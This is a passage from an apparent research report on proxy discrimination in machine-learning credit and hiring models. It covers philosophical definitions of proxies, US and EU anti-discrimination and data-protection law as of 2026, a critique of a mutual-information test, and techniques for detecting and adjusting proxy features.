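Their wording counts postcode as a proxy for race, as most people would expect, but it also covers many other cases. Suppose that only wealth affects repayment, that the bank has no record of it, and that postcode and race are both rough signs of it. Giving the model an applicant's race would reduce its reliance on postcode, but so would telling it whether the applicant owns a car. By that test, postcode is partly a proxy for race and partly for car ownership. The wording is therefore more useful for measuring how far a feature acts as a proxy than for sorting features into proxies and others.

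Even the measurement can be misleading. Tschantz gives the example of ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. If two inputs predict the target equally well, it gives each half the weight it would give either alone. An auditor will therefore conclude that whichever input they start with was standing in for the other. They need knowledge of the subject to tell which input is actually the proxy.

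### Why capable models find proxies

Prince and Schwarcz call unintentional proxy discrimination by AI "virtually inevitable" when the law forbids the use of an attribute that is "directly predictive", meaning that no other available data capture its predictive power more directly. Unlike a traditional statistician, who starts with a theory about which factors matter, a machine-learning algorithm searches for whatever predicts the target. If genes affect insurance claims and the model has no genetic test results, any data that partly reveal those results will improve its predictions. Like Hellman, they expect a model that loses an obvious substitute, such as family medical history, to use less obvious ones, such as television viewing and spending. The substitute improves as the model gets more data. Their claim assumes, though, that the remaining data reveal the attribute, and Fuster and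 colleagues' mortgage data revealed race only moderately well.

How long a model has reason to do this depends on why the attribute predicts the target. Prince and Schwarcz distinguish causal, opaque and indirect cases:

- The gene for Huntington's disease causes the disease, and no other variable helps to predict who will develop it. A model without the gene test will always gain from a substitute.
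- Sex predicts car-insurance claims partly because young women tend to drive more carefully than young men, and care is hard to measure. Sensors that record sudden stops may eventually make sex unnecessary.
- An employer who needs tall workers may have no record of applicants' heights. Sex is a rough guide to height, and Netflix viewing is a rough guide to sex. If the employer records height, the model no longer needs either.

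One attribute can belong to all three groups. Sex predicts life expectancy through hormones, through social roles that are hard to quantify, and through habits such as smoking. Race in lending mostly resembles the second and third groups. In the town where employers lay off Black workers first, a model given employment records might no longer predict better by tracking race. More data could therefore reduce the bank's problem but worsen the insurer's.

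### History and intention

According to Hellman, Gabbrielle Johnson's *The Hard Proxy Problem* (2025) holds that a feature is a proxy for a protected class if it picks out the people it does because of a causal chain that began with discrimination against that class. On this view, postcode is a proxy for race if past discrimination explains who lives where. Membership of the support group probably isn't a proxy for genes. Hellman points out that people with a genetic predisposition to a disease, and their families, might seek each other's company even in a society that had never mistreated them.

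Johnson's account doesn't require a proxy to be correlated with the sensitive attribute now. Imagine a district that banks once refused to serve because its residents were Black. The housing decayed, the residents moved away, and the district is now as white as the rest of the city. On Johnson's account, a model that gives the current residents low scores because of the decay may still be using a proxy for race, although nobody could infer race from the postcode. The account can explain why such a model seems to prolong an old injustice, but it is less clear why a bank's treatment of the district's current white applicants should count as treatment on the basis of race.

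Under US constitutional law, by contrast, a neutral feature is a proxy only if the decision-maker chose it because of its link to the attribute. Neither the insurer nor the bank did that, so neither model uses a proxy by this test. Hellman notes that machine learning would produce almost no proxies under it.

*Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* applies this approach to a bank whose model predicts more defaults among divorced people. The bank may not refuse loans because of marital status, but it may consider changes of surname and the number of joint accounts, as long as its purpose isn't to refuse divorced applicants. The article notes that if a variable correlates conspicuously with race and does little to achieve a lawful goal, it is hard to believe that someone chose it innocently. In such cases, a strong correlation can be evidence of intention, even though it isn't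 part of the definition.

A bank might also discover that postcode works mainly because it tracks race, and keep using it for the sake of accuracy. Prince and Schwarcz allow that discrimination may be intentional when a firm knows its model is discriminating and continues to use it. Tschantz quotes the legal scholars Larry Alexander and Kevin Cole, who argue that once an institution knows why such a rule works, keeping it is morally almost the same as having adopted it for that reason. James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich, whom Tschantz also quotes, object to any test that depends only on what an employer knows, because it gives firms an incentive not to examine their models.

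### What the label is for

Hellman argues that all these accounts describe ways people use the word "proxy", and that nothing about the word itself shows which is correct. She thinks people want to know whether to treat a feature as if it were the protected attribute. If it should be treated that way, anyone who uses the feature has to meet the same demanding standard of justification as for using the attribute itself. Using it will often, but not always, be wrong. Whether a feature deserves this treatment depends on what discrimination is and on why the attribute is protected.

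On one view of discrimination, a person discriminates by race only if they take race as a reason for acting. On another, they discriminate if race causes the worse treatment. Hellman gives the example of an employer who consciously rejects race as a factor but unconsciously underrates a Black candidate. He discriminates according to the second view but not the first. A model has no reasons of its own, so only proxies that people choose deliberately count under the first view. The second view is compatible with all the accounts above.

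The second view assumes that race can be isolated as a cause. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is disputed. Race is embedded in so many other social facts that it may be impossible to change it while holding the rest fixed. Some philosophers therefore propose that the perception of race, rather than race itself, causes the worse treatment. Others, such as Lily Hu, hold that some facts correlated with being Black are part of what it is to be Black. Postcode might then be an aspect of race rather than a proxy for it. Hellman replies that this often makes no practical difference, because an aspect of race and a proxy for it should be treated the same way.

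Hellman thinks race and sex are protected because treating people differently on those grounds is especially likely to demean them. She therefore counts a feature as a proxy if the attribute plays a causal role and using the feature expresses something similar to using the attribute. Marking down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, clearly uses a proxy for sex. Postcode is a less clear proxy for race, but she finds it plausible because lenders' history of refusing Black neighbourhoods has given exclusion by area a racial meaning. Under her test, a university that prefers applicants whose parents didn't graduate is not using a proxy for race, even if it adopted the preference to admit more Black students.

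Charging members of the support group more expresses much the same as charging people with the disease gene more, so Hellman's approach probably makes membership a proxy too. But the law may protect genes for other reasons. Prince and Schwarcz discuss laws that aim to spread risk or avoid deterring people from socially valuable behaviour. A higher premium for members would leave the risk with the people who carry the gene, and might keep them away from a group that helps them. On those grounds, membership should count as a proxy whatever the premium expresses.

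### Perfect proxies

Davies and Douglas (2020), in *Learning to Discriminate*, call a combination of inputs a perfect proxy for race if adding race itself would not change the model's classifications. They discuss software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend, and ask whether a perfect proxy would be worse than the imperfect ones in older, simpler tools.

On some explanations of why discrimination is wrong, the newer software is no worse than the older tools. If discrimination is wrong because it penalises people for things they can't control, the older tools do this too, for example by using age. If it is wrong because it fails to treat people as individuals, the newer software may do better because it draws finer distinctions.

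If using a proxy is wrong because of its bad outcomes, whether a perfect proxy is wrong depends on whether the older tool overstates or understates a group's risk. Suppose members of a racial group are more often poor, which raises their rate of reoffending, but also have stronger family ties, which lower it. A tool that records poverty but not family ties overstates the group's risk, and a perfect proxy would correct the error. If the older tool understates the risk, a perfect proxy will classify more of the group's members as dangerous. In both cases, the perfect proxy produces the same classifications as a model that uses race openly. The psychological harm may still differ, because people can't feel humiliated by a practice they don't know about.

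The best argument that a perfect proxy is worse than a weak one is that using it may express more disrespect. Davies and Douglas imagine that the people of Springfield hate everyone from the neighbouring town of Shelbyville, without knowing that Springfield is entirely white and Shelbyville entirely Black. They then learn this, and that racism helped drive Black families out of Springfield generations ago. If they go on shunning people from Shelbyville, this now plausibly expresses contempt for Black people. That would be much less clear if Shelbyville were only 55 per cent Black. Davies and Douglas conclude that once people know that software contains a perfect proxy, using it without trying to reduce the harm may be as disrespectful as using race openly, and more disrespectful than using a weak proxy.

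Their definition covers two different kinds of model, however. One identifies everyone's race, as home town does in the Shelbyville example. The other measures poverty, family ties and other causes of reoffending so thoroughly that adding race wouldn't improve its predictions, even if the model can't reliably tell who is Black. The argument about disrespect applies to the first kind. Prince and Schwarcz wouldn't consider the second kind proxy discrimination, because its usefulness comes from the causes themselves.

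### A variable that nobody chose

Suppose the bank's network combines school, postcode and hundreds of kinds of purchase into an internal variable. It is higher for most Black applicants, and swapping its value between applicants changes their scores. Nobody chose this variable, and no everyday word describes what it measures. The table compares the verdicts on this variable with those on the two original examples.

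| Account | Support group, for genes | Postcode, for race | Learned variable, for race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prince and Schwarcz, read as "only" | Yes | No | Only if it is useful for nothing else |
| Prince and Schwarcz, "at least in part" | Yes | Yes, if race helps predict repayment | Usually, on the same condition |
| Johnson | Probably not | Yes | Depends on the history behind its inputs |
| Intention | No | No | No, unless someone keeps it for its link to race |
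| Hellman | Probably | Plausibly | Unclear |

Tschantz considers only a model's inputs, but two of his elements are easy to apply to internal variables, since a probe can measure a variable's capacity and a swap can measure its use. Capacity-induced use is harder to test because Tschantz's test for a proxy's origin involves retraining the algorithm on altered data. Postcode is the same input after retraining, but a retrained network has new internal variables, and possibly none that corresponds to the old one. Auditors can still compare how strongly the two networks encode and use race, as Brown and colleagues did for age. That comparison would show why the network tracks race, but not why it has this particular variable.

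An auditor who has data on applicants' race can apply Prince and Schwarcz's criterion without retraining the model, by checking whether the variable still predicts repayment among applicants of the same race. If it doesn't, it is a proxy on either reading. This is unlikely to be the usual result, because training doesn't require a network to represent race separately from wealth or region when all three help predict repayment. Most learned variables will probably be mixtures, like postcode in the third town, and whether they count as proxies will again depend on the choice between "only" and "at least in part".

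Johnson's account gives an answer when someone can show that a variable picks out certain people because of past discrimination. Historians can do this for a district. But when a variable combines hundreds of purchases, some may reflect segregation and others only taste, and there is no obvious way to combine their histories into one answer.

Some programs may have no internal variable to judge as a proxy. Johnson's earlier article *Algorithmic Bias* describes a program that decides whether someone is good with computers by finding the people closest to them in age and copying the majority's label. If most of the older people in its data are labelled "bad", it will label older newcomers "bad" too, though it contains no rule about older people. A lending program that similarly compared applicants by postcode and purchases could reproduce a racial pattern without computing anything that tracks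 race. Auditors would then have to judge its inputs or the program as a whole.

On the intention account, the learned variable's link to race is accidental at first, because the bank did not intend it. If a probe reveals that the variable tracks race and the bank keeps it, the bank can no longer say it did not know. This raises the same question as postcode did, namely whether the bank now intends to use race.

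Hellman's first condition is easy to meet, since race plausibly affects where people live and study. Her second is harder to meet, because a variable that nobody has heard of has no social meaning, and using it expresses nothing in particular. Auditors could give it a meaning by announcing that the bank's network contains "a variable for race", but it would be strange if applicants had a complaint only after the announcement. Someone who thinks race is protected to prevent further disadvantage can avoid this result by looking at the variable's effects instead of its meaning.

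According to *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, no formal property makes a variable a racial proxy. Classifying a variable as one is a political and moral choice, which programmers now often make in place of judges. The article also warns that algorithms can create new classes of people and give them different opportunities. For example, the bank's variable might group Black applicants from poor districts with recent immigrants and people who changed schools often. A probe for race would detect part of this pattern, but the group as a whole matches no protected attribute, so we cannot tell from any of the accounts what the variable is a proxy for.

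## When does the law treat use of a proxy as use of the attribute?

Whether the bank may keep a learned variable that tracks race depends on where it lends and what kind of loan it offers. Under US law, relying on a neutral-looking factor counts as treating people differently because of race only if somebody intended that. European law doesn't require intent, but the factor usually has to be tied to race much more closely than postcode is. Both systems also allow claims based on a rule's effects, which the lender can answer by justifying the rule. In 2026 the US consumer-credit regulator withdrew its support for such claims.

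### "Because of" or "in spite of"

Helen Feeney scored well on the Massachusetts civil-service examinations, but state law ranked every qualified veteran above her, and more than 98 per cent of the state's veterans were men. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). It held that discriminatory purpose requires more than knowing that a rule will harm women. The legislature must have chosen or reaffirmed the rule at least partly "because of" its adverse effects on women, not merely "in spite of" them.

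Swisher, in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, a 2026 law-review essay, calls this approach essentially useless for algorithms because an optimisation process has no intent. But people choose what a model predicts, approve the model and can withdraw it, so a court can ask what they intended. The harder problem is that the test assumes a rule's aim is separate from its harm. The Massachusetts law would have rewarded veterans just as well if half of them had been women. But in the town where only race affects repayment, postcode improves the bank's forecast only by giving lower scores to the area where more Black people live. Those lower scores are how the bank gets the accuracy it wants. One could say the bank keeps postcode because of that burden or in spite of it, and *Feeney* gives no way to decide which description is right.

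An employer that openly uses a sensitive attribute cannot justify it by showing that the attribute is an accurate predictor. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that made women pay more into its pension scheme because women live longer on average. The law treats proxies differently. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), a man said his employer had fired him to stop his pension from vesting. The Court held that this would not in itself be age discrimination, even though age and years of service are correlated. It left open whether acting on an assumed correlation between pension status and age would be. Using a proxy in this sense requires a person who has the correlation in mind, but a model can learn in training to use a correlation that nobody has noticed.

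### The 2026 credit rule

Regulation B used to include an "effects test", its name for disparate-impact liability. A lender could defend a practice with unequal effects only if the practice met a legitimate business need that less unequal methods could not reasonably meet as well. The CFPB removed this test in a final rule published in April 2026, which took effect on July 21.

The new official commentary allows neutral criteria unless they function as proxies and are "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" on the basis of protected characteristics. The commentary doesn't define a proxy or explain how closely one must track the attribute, but a case about a learned variable will usually be decided on intention before those questions arise. Nobody designed the bank's variable, so a claim would have to rest on the word "applied". An applicant could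 argue that a bank applies a proxy intentionally if it keeps using the variable after discovering what it tracks. The bank would answer that it intends only to predict repayment, which raises the difficulty with *Feeney* again.

The commentary on credit scoring is also awkward to apply to neural networks. Age is the only protected characteristic it allows as a variable, and older applicants can't lose points for it. The commentary states that scoring systems generally "treat all applicants objectively" and so avoid disparate treatment, though problems could arise if staff use their own discretion alongside the score. In 2026, the CFPB deleted the passage's warning that neutral factors in a scoring system could still fail the effects test.

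That reassurance makes sense for a scorecard with a known list of variables. With a neural network, objective treatment may mean only that the same formula applies to everyone, and that formula may include an estimate of race. The commentary doesn't settle whether the ban on using race "as a variable" covers an estimate that the network computes internally.

Critics told the CFPB that intent is especially hard to prove when AI models make the decisions. The CFPB replied that neutral policies can still be unlawful if they are proxies or pretexts. It added that disparate-impact liability could burden AI developers and make it harder to expand credit, and that in any case the absence of such liability was attributable to Congress. Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could still estimate applicants' race to check their own compliance. It declined, saying the necessary guidance would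 be too detailed for a regulation. The rule therefore gives banks the incentive Grimmelmann and Westreich warned about, which is to avoid examining their own models.

The CFPB bases its legal argument on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under statutes that refer to the consequences of an action, such as the Fair Housing Act, which forbids making a home "otherwise unavailable" because of race. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, which the CFPB reads as referring to reasons, not results. The CFPB acknowledges that a 1976 Senate report pointed courts to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the founding disparate-impact case, but considers the report insufficient without support in the Act's text. It also counts only two federal appeals courts that have found disparate-impact liability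 under the Act, both with little analysis, and two that assumed it without deciding.

The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* replies that *Griggs* itself used the phrase "on the basis of", and that Congress wrote the Act with that case in mind. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), federal judges interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to agencies, so a judge could reject the CFPB's reading and still accept a disparate-impact claim under the Act.

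Two pending lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first in Washington, DC, without asking the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs.

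### Where effects still count

Mortgage applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to repeal its regulations on such claims, but it can't overturn *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court decision that allows them. Applicants for car loans, credit cards and personal loans have to rely on state law or persuade a court to reject the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

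New Jersey has gone furthest in the opposite direction. In December 2025 its Division on Civil Rights adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule for employment, housing, home lending and several other fields. On September 3, 2026, the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) summarises the complaint, which alleges that under the rule a challenger can rely on census figures instead of data on a lender's own applicants, and need not show that a gap is large or statistically significant. The lender must then prove that no less discriminatory method would have achieved its goal. According to the complaint, state officials have indicated that the rule's provisions on automated decision tools apply to lending.

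The association argues that the safest way to comply would be to take race into account, which federal law forbids. This argument is somewhat persuasive for a lender that adjusts individual scores by race, but less so for one that drops a variable for all applicants after finding that it works mainly by tracking race. No judge had ruled on the suit when Romero reported it the next day.

California and Illinois have rules for employers that explicitly mention proxies. California's regulations on automated decision systems, in force since October 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic or category "closely correlated with" a protected one. This definition covers anything that could stand in for a protected characteristic, whether or not it is used that way, but an employer is liable only if its use of the proxy discriminates. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 forbids employers to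 use AI that has the effect of discriminating, and separately forbids them to use zip codes as a proxy for protected classes. Compliance with the zip code ban is easy to check, but the rule on effects matters more for learned proxies, which can draw on other inputs. Both states' rules apply to employers, so they don't govern the bank's loans.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

In the leading US case on algorithmic screening, the court treated claims about intent differently from claims about effects. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that use Workday's recruitment software and was rejected every time. He sued Workday in 2023. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a federal judge in California dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination in July 2024 but let his disparate-impact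 claims proceed. She found it plausible that the software was rejecting him for something other than his qualifications. Her reasons included the number of rejections, some of which arrived within an hour and outside business hours, and the allegation that Workday had used biased training data.

The court dismissed the claim because Mobley had not plausibly alleged that Workday intended to discriminate, according to Law and the Workplace, an employment-law blog. That ground is narrower than Swisher's explanation that an algorithm has no intent. A plaintiff who could show that a vendor had found a proxy in its software and deliberately kept it would have a stronger case.

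Such evidence is hard to obtain. Swisher reports that in May 2026 the court refused to give Mobley the data from Workday's bias tests because it accepted that the company's lawyers had selected the data to give legal advice. Law firms now advise companies to run their bias tests through lawyers for this reason. Mobley may still be able to get the underlying records.

The case now includes a claim about proxies. HR Dive (2026) reports that an amended complaint in March alleged that Workday's tools used interruptions in employment and medical leave as data points. On June 22, the judge allowed one plaintiff's disability claim to proceed because of her new allegations about proxies, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*,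 quotes the company's reply that its technology "looks only at job qualifications". Both sides could be right about the inputs, because software that reads only a work history can still rank people by signs of illness.

The ruling decides only that the allegations, if true, could support a claim. It also has limited relevance to credit, because the Americans with Disabilities Act expressly covers hiring standards that "have the effect of discrimination", and the CFPB finds no such wording in the credit statute. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the judge refused in July to let Workday immediately appeal her decision to allow disparate-impact claims by older applicants.

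### Direct discrimination in Europe

Elisabeth Dekker applied for a job at a Dutch youth training centre and told the selection committee that she was pregnant. The committee considered her the best candidate. The centre refused to hire her because its insurer would not reimburse the benefits it would have to pay during her maternity leave. In 1990 the Court of Justice ruled that this was direct discrimination on grounds of sex, since only women can be refused a job because of pregnancy. It made no difference that the centre's reason was financial, that no men had applied, or that nobody had proved the centre was at fault.

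The European judges looked at who could suffer the disadvantage, but in *Geduldig v. Aiello* (1974) the US Supreme Court had looked at whether the rule itself named sex. California's disability insurance excluded normal pregnancy, and the Court held that this divided people into pregnant women and everyone else, a group that also included women. Congress later changed the law for employment.

Later European decisions stated the *Dekker* principle more generally, holding that treatment based on a criterion "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic counts as treatment based on that characteristic. In *Hay* (2013), a French bank gave certain benefits only to employees who married. Same-sex couples could not marry in France at the time, so the Court found direct discrimination based on sexual orientation. The classification matters because an employer or lender can normally justify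 indirect discrimination by showing that its rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim, but there is no such general defence for direct discrimination.

Weerts and colleagues apply this principle to algorithms. They argue that a model treats someone "on grounds of" a protected characteristic only if a proxy is inextricably linked to that characteristic (capacity) and the model relies on the proxy (use). An auditor could assess capacity from data on who has the proxy, and could assess use by intervening on the proxy. These tests exclude a variable that a probe can read but later layers ignore, as well as a model whose decisions merely happen to correlate with race.

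The capacity test requires a tight link in one direction only. Everyone the training centre could have rejected for being pregnant was a woman, but most women were not pregnant. A general measure of correlation can therefore miss the link. Postcode fails the test because the bank also gives lower scores to white people in Eastside. The learned variable probably fails too, since it is high for most Black applicants and presumably for some white ones. So a proxy that sometimes misidentifies people's race may escape the rule on direct discrimination because of its mistakes. A court could accept a very strong statistical link instead of an exact one, but in the clearest cases so far, biology or law had made the link exact.

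A 2017 Court of Justice ruling suggests caution in treating a proxy as the attribute itself. Jyske Finans, a Danish lender, asked a customer for extra proof of identity because his driving licence showed that he was born in Bosnia. The court found neither direct nor indirect discrimination by ethnic origin, because a person's country of birth does not by itself establish their ethnicity.

A claimant can also prove direct discrimination by showing the reason for the treatment. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had installed its meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mostly Roma district, too high for customers to read, and at eye level elsewhere. The company said it did this because of tampering. The Court held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or maintained the practice for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most of the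 residents. The claimant was a shopkeeper who was not Roma. So a district can stand in for ethnicity without matching it exactly, provided that ethnicity is the reason for the treatment. The test doesn't require hostility, but it does depend on someone's reasons, so it is harder to apply to a variable that nobody chose.

### Is the inference itself regulated?

European data-protection law might apply to the bank's variable even if the variable never changes a decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the processing of "special categories" of data, which include data revealing racial or ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation, but not sex or age. An organisation that processes special-category data needs explicit consent or another specific exception, and an ordinary business interest is not enough.

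In case C-184/20 (2022), the Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that required officials' declarations of interests, including their partners' names, to appear online. A partner's name can reveal a person's sexual orientation. The Court ruled that data count as sensitive if someone could work out a sensitive fact from them by comparison or deduction. A merely probable inference can be enough, since in *Lindenapotheke* (2024) the Court treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data even though the customer might have been buying for someone else.

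On a broad reading, the bank's variable is sensitive data because anyone with access to the network could infer an applicant's race from it. This reading would also cover the purchase records that went into the variable, and perhaps postcodes in a segregated city. Because almost everything reveals a little about race, it has the problem that Tschantz identified with rules against capacity. On a narrower reading, the decisions concern facts that a person could readily deduce from published or recorded data, but nobody at the bank has deduced anything. The Court has not decided whether an unread number inside a network is sensitive data.

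If the broad reading is right, a lender could break two EU rules by using inputs that reveal ethnicity, and nobody would have to prove discrimination. The GDPR generally forbids fully automated decisions based on special-category data without explicit consent or a substantial public interest. A consumer-credit directive that member states had to apply from November 2026 also excludes such data from creditworthiness assessments.

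Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited systems that categorise individuals by their biometric data, such as their faces, in order to infer their race, political opinions, trade-union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban does not cover the bank's model, which uses no biometric data. It also depends on a system's purpose, and an instrumental intermediate is by definition not the purpose. The face classifiers in which Song and Shmatikov found race do use biometric data, but they would probably fall outside the ban too, because their purpose was to identify gender, which is not on the list.

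The Act treats credit scoring as high-risk, so providers must examine their data for possible bias. It also lets them process special-category data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, so a bank that met the conditions could train a probe for race. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and delaying the high-risk rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. It also proposed a GDPR exception for sensitive data that remain in AI training sets despite efforts to remove them. This exception would make it easier to build models on revealing data, but would not make discriminatory lending lawful.

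### A limit on mutual information

Swisher wants to replace questions about intent and use with a number. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here X is race, Y is the model's decision and H is entropy, measured in bits. The result is zero if race and the decision are independent. With two equally large groups and a yes-or-no decision, it can reach one bit, in which case each can be determined from the other. In Swisher's example, a hiring model recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants, which gives 0.278 bits. Above a ceiling of, say, 0.1 bits, the law would presume proxy discrimination. The company would then have to show that it had a compelling interest and that no less discriminatory design existed.

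The proposal has practical advantages. It requires no evidence of anyone's state of mind and no access to the model's internals. Swisher also argues that it spares plaintiffs from having to identify the one feature that causes a disparity, although the judge in *Mobley* has already accepted the use of algorithmic screening tools as a single practice that plaintiffs can challenge.

However, Swisher's test measures the wrong thing for identifying proxies. Datta and colleagues also measure association with mutual information, but they apply it to a program's intermediate computations and require that those computations also influence the decision. Swisher applies it to the decision itself and has no second condition. The table shows the results for several examples, assuming the two groups are the same size.

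| Decisions | Mutual information, in bits | Above 0.1? |
|---|---|---|
| Swisher's model recommends 80% of white and 20% of Black applicants | 0.278 | Yes |
| A model recommends 80% of white and 60% of Black applicants | 0.035 | No |
| An employer rejects only pregnant applicants, who make up 6% of the women | 0.031 | No |
| Datta and colleagues' retailer sends advertisements according to pregnancy and reading habits | 0 | No |
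| The bank approves everyone in Westside and nobody in Eastside | 0.189 | Yes |

The ceiling would miss a standard case of direct discrimination, as the example of the pregnant applicants shows. It would also miss the retailer's hidden use of pregnancy. If the racial differences in the language models' activations affected individual cases, the ceiling would miss that too, because the models gave equal decisions overall.

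In the last row, the bank lends only where it predicts a repayment rate of at least 85 per cent, so it approves 75 per cent of white applicants and 25 per cent of Black ones. The mutual information is 0.189 bits both in the town where only race affects repayment and in the town where race has no effect once postcode is known. The test therefore measures disparate impact, because mutual information can't distinguish a stand-in for race from a factor that predicts repayment in its own right and happens to be unevenly distributed between racial groups.

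Even for that purpose, the suggested ceiling is lenient. Swisher compares it to the four-fifths rule, a US guideline that treats a selection rate below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The second model in the table fails the four-fifths rule, since 60 is 75 per cent of 80, but it stays far below the ceiling. Two groups' rates equally far above and below 50 per cent would have to be about 68 and 32 per cent to reach the ceiling of 0.1 bits.

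The result also depends on the size of the groups. If only 5 per cent of the applicants in Swisher's example were Black, the same recommendation rates would give 0.056 bits and pass. Swisher's alternative measure corrects for this by dividing by the entropy of the protected characteristic, which gives 20 per cent, above the proposed limit of 10 per cent. The employer who rejects pregnant applicants would still pass, at 3 per cent.

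Swisher also expects the calculation to require no new data. That may be true in hiring, but creditors generally may not ask applicants about their race, except for purposes such as a self-test. A regulator could still use a limit on mutual information to select models for closer examination, and Swisher proposes official impact assessments before companies deploy their systems. A finding of proxy use would then require evidence about internal variables, which the limit does not cover.

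### One loan model in two legal systems

The table shows the likely outcomes if the bank offers personal loans and mortgages in both the United States and the European Union. The second column assumes that courts accept the CFPB's interpretation and that no state law provides more protection.

| What the bank does | US personal loan | US mortgage | EU loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters race as an input | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful, direct discrimination |
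| Picks postcode in order to refuse Black applicants | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful, direct discrimination |
| Uses a learned variable without knowing that it tracks race | Lawful | Lawful if justified | Lawful if justified |
| Discovers the link and keeps the variable for accuracy | Disputed | Must at least be justified | Must at least be justified, possibly direct discrimination |
| Has equal approval rates, but the variable changes individual decisions | Lawful without intent | Uncertain | Probably lawful unless the link is inextricable |

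The legal systems agree when a person deliberately uses race, but differ most when a model has learned a variable that nobody knows about. Under the CFPB's interpretation, a rejected applicant for a US personal loan has no claim, however strongly the variable tracks race and affects the score. In the EU, the applicant can point to the unequal refusal rates, and the bank must then show that its model is an appropriate and necessary way to predict repayment. This could be harder if the model is opaque. In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court of Justice held that an employer had to prove its pay system was not discriminatory where nobody could understand how the system worked and women earned less on average.

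A US mortgage applicant's position is closer to the European's. The same was true of car loan applicants under the former federal credit regulation. The differences within US law are therefore now as large as those between the United States and Europe.

If the bank trains a probe and finds the variable, its legal position changes even though the model stays the same. In the EU, *CHEZ* covers practices that a company maintains for reasons relating to ethnic origin. An applicant could argue that this includes keeping a variable because its link to ethnicity makes it predictive. If that argument succeeded, accuracy would be no defence. In the US, *Feeney* covers a decision "reaffirmed" because of its adverse effects on a group, but the bank can reply that it kept the variable in spite of those effects. No court in either system has decided such a case about a model's internal variable.

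Equal approval rates would not necessarily protect the bank from a discrimination claim in the United States. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency used a written test that a disproportionate number of Black employees failed, then promoted enough of those who passed to make the final results favour Black candidates. The Supreme Court held that the final results did not excuse the test, because the statute protects individuals as well as groups. But *Teal* was an employment case, and employees who failed the test could go no further in the promotion process. A variable inside the bank's network only raises or lowers a score, so a court would have to decide whether a step that applicants never see can count as a barrier.

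## Can the attribute be removed without losing the task?

A bank that finds a variable tracking race in its network may prefer to remove it rather than defend it in court. It can change the inputs, the training, the network's activations or, if it uses a language model, the instructions. How much accuracy the bank loses depends on how much it wants to remove. Hiding race from one kind of classifier can reduce accuracy only slightly, but equalizing approval rates between groups that repay at different rates may reduce it more.

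### Testing and adjusting the inputs

The simplest remedy is to drop the features that stand in for race, which requires a rule for identifying them. One rule would be to drop any feature with a value that identifies members of a group with 95 per cent certainty. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (November 2026), Nirek Sharma shows that such a rule is much more lenient towards proxies for small groups than towards proxies for large ones.

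Let π be the group's share of all applicants. Let B be the strength of evidence, meaning how many times more common a value is among the group's members than among everyone else. By Bayes' rule, the group's share among applicants with that value is

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

For a group that makes up half of all applicants, the 95 per cent cut-off corresponds to a B of 19. For a group that makes up 3 per cent, it corresponds to a B of about 614, so a value 600 times more common in that group than among other applicants would still pass. Sharma therefore fixes B and calculates a separate threshold T for each group. With B at 19, T is 95 per cent for the larger group and 37 per cent for the smaller one. The test flags a feature if the group's share reaches T at any value or within any range of values.

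This detects proxies that averages miss. In one synthetic example, group members made up 91 per cent of the cases in a narrow range of a feature, although the feature's overall correlation with membership was only 0.02.

The result depends heavily on B, which the lender chooses. Three quarters of the bank's Eastside borrowers and one quarter of its Westside borrowers are Black. If the two postcodes have the same number of borrowers, living in Eastside is three times as common among Black borrowers as among others, so the test flags postcode when B is 3 but not when it is 19. Sharma suggests using features that lenders already accept, such as credit scores, as reference points for B, which could build current practice into the standard. The test also measures only capacity, so it can flag a feature that a model uses for reasons unrelated to race.

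The lender can adjust a flagged feature instead of dropping it. A second model uses each applicant's other features to calculate a correction, which the lender adds to the original value. This model is trained to reduce the group's largest share in any range of the adjusted feature, with a penalty for large corrections. It needs data on the protected attribute only during training.

In synthetic tests, every flagged feature passed after adjustment. The strongly predictive ones kept 68 to 90 per cent of the gain in AUC that dropping them would have lost. Sharma also predicted incomes from Californian census data, where a lack of schooling was a sign of being in the census category "some other race". Dropping education lowered the AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. When a neural network adjusted education instead, education kept 51 to 89 per cent of its contribution at the three settings that most reduced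 its proxy capacity.

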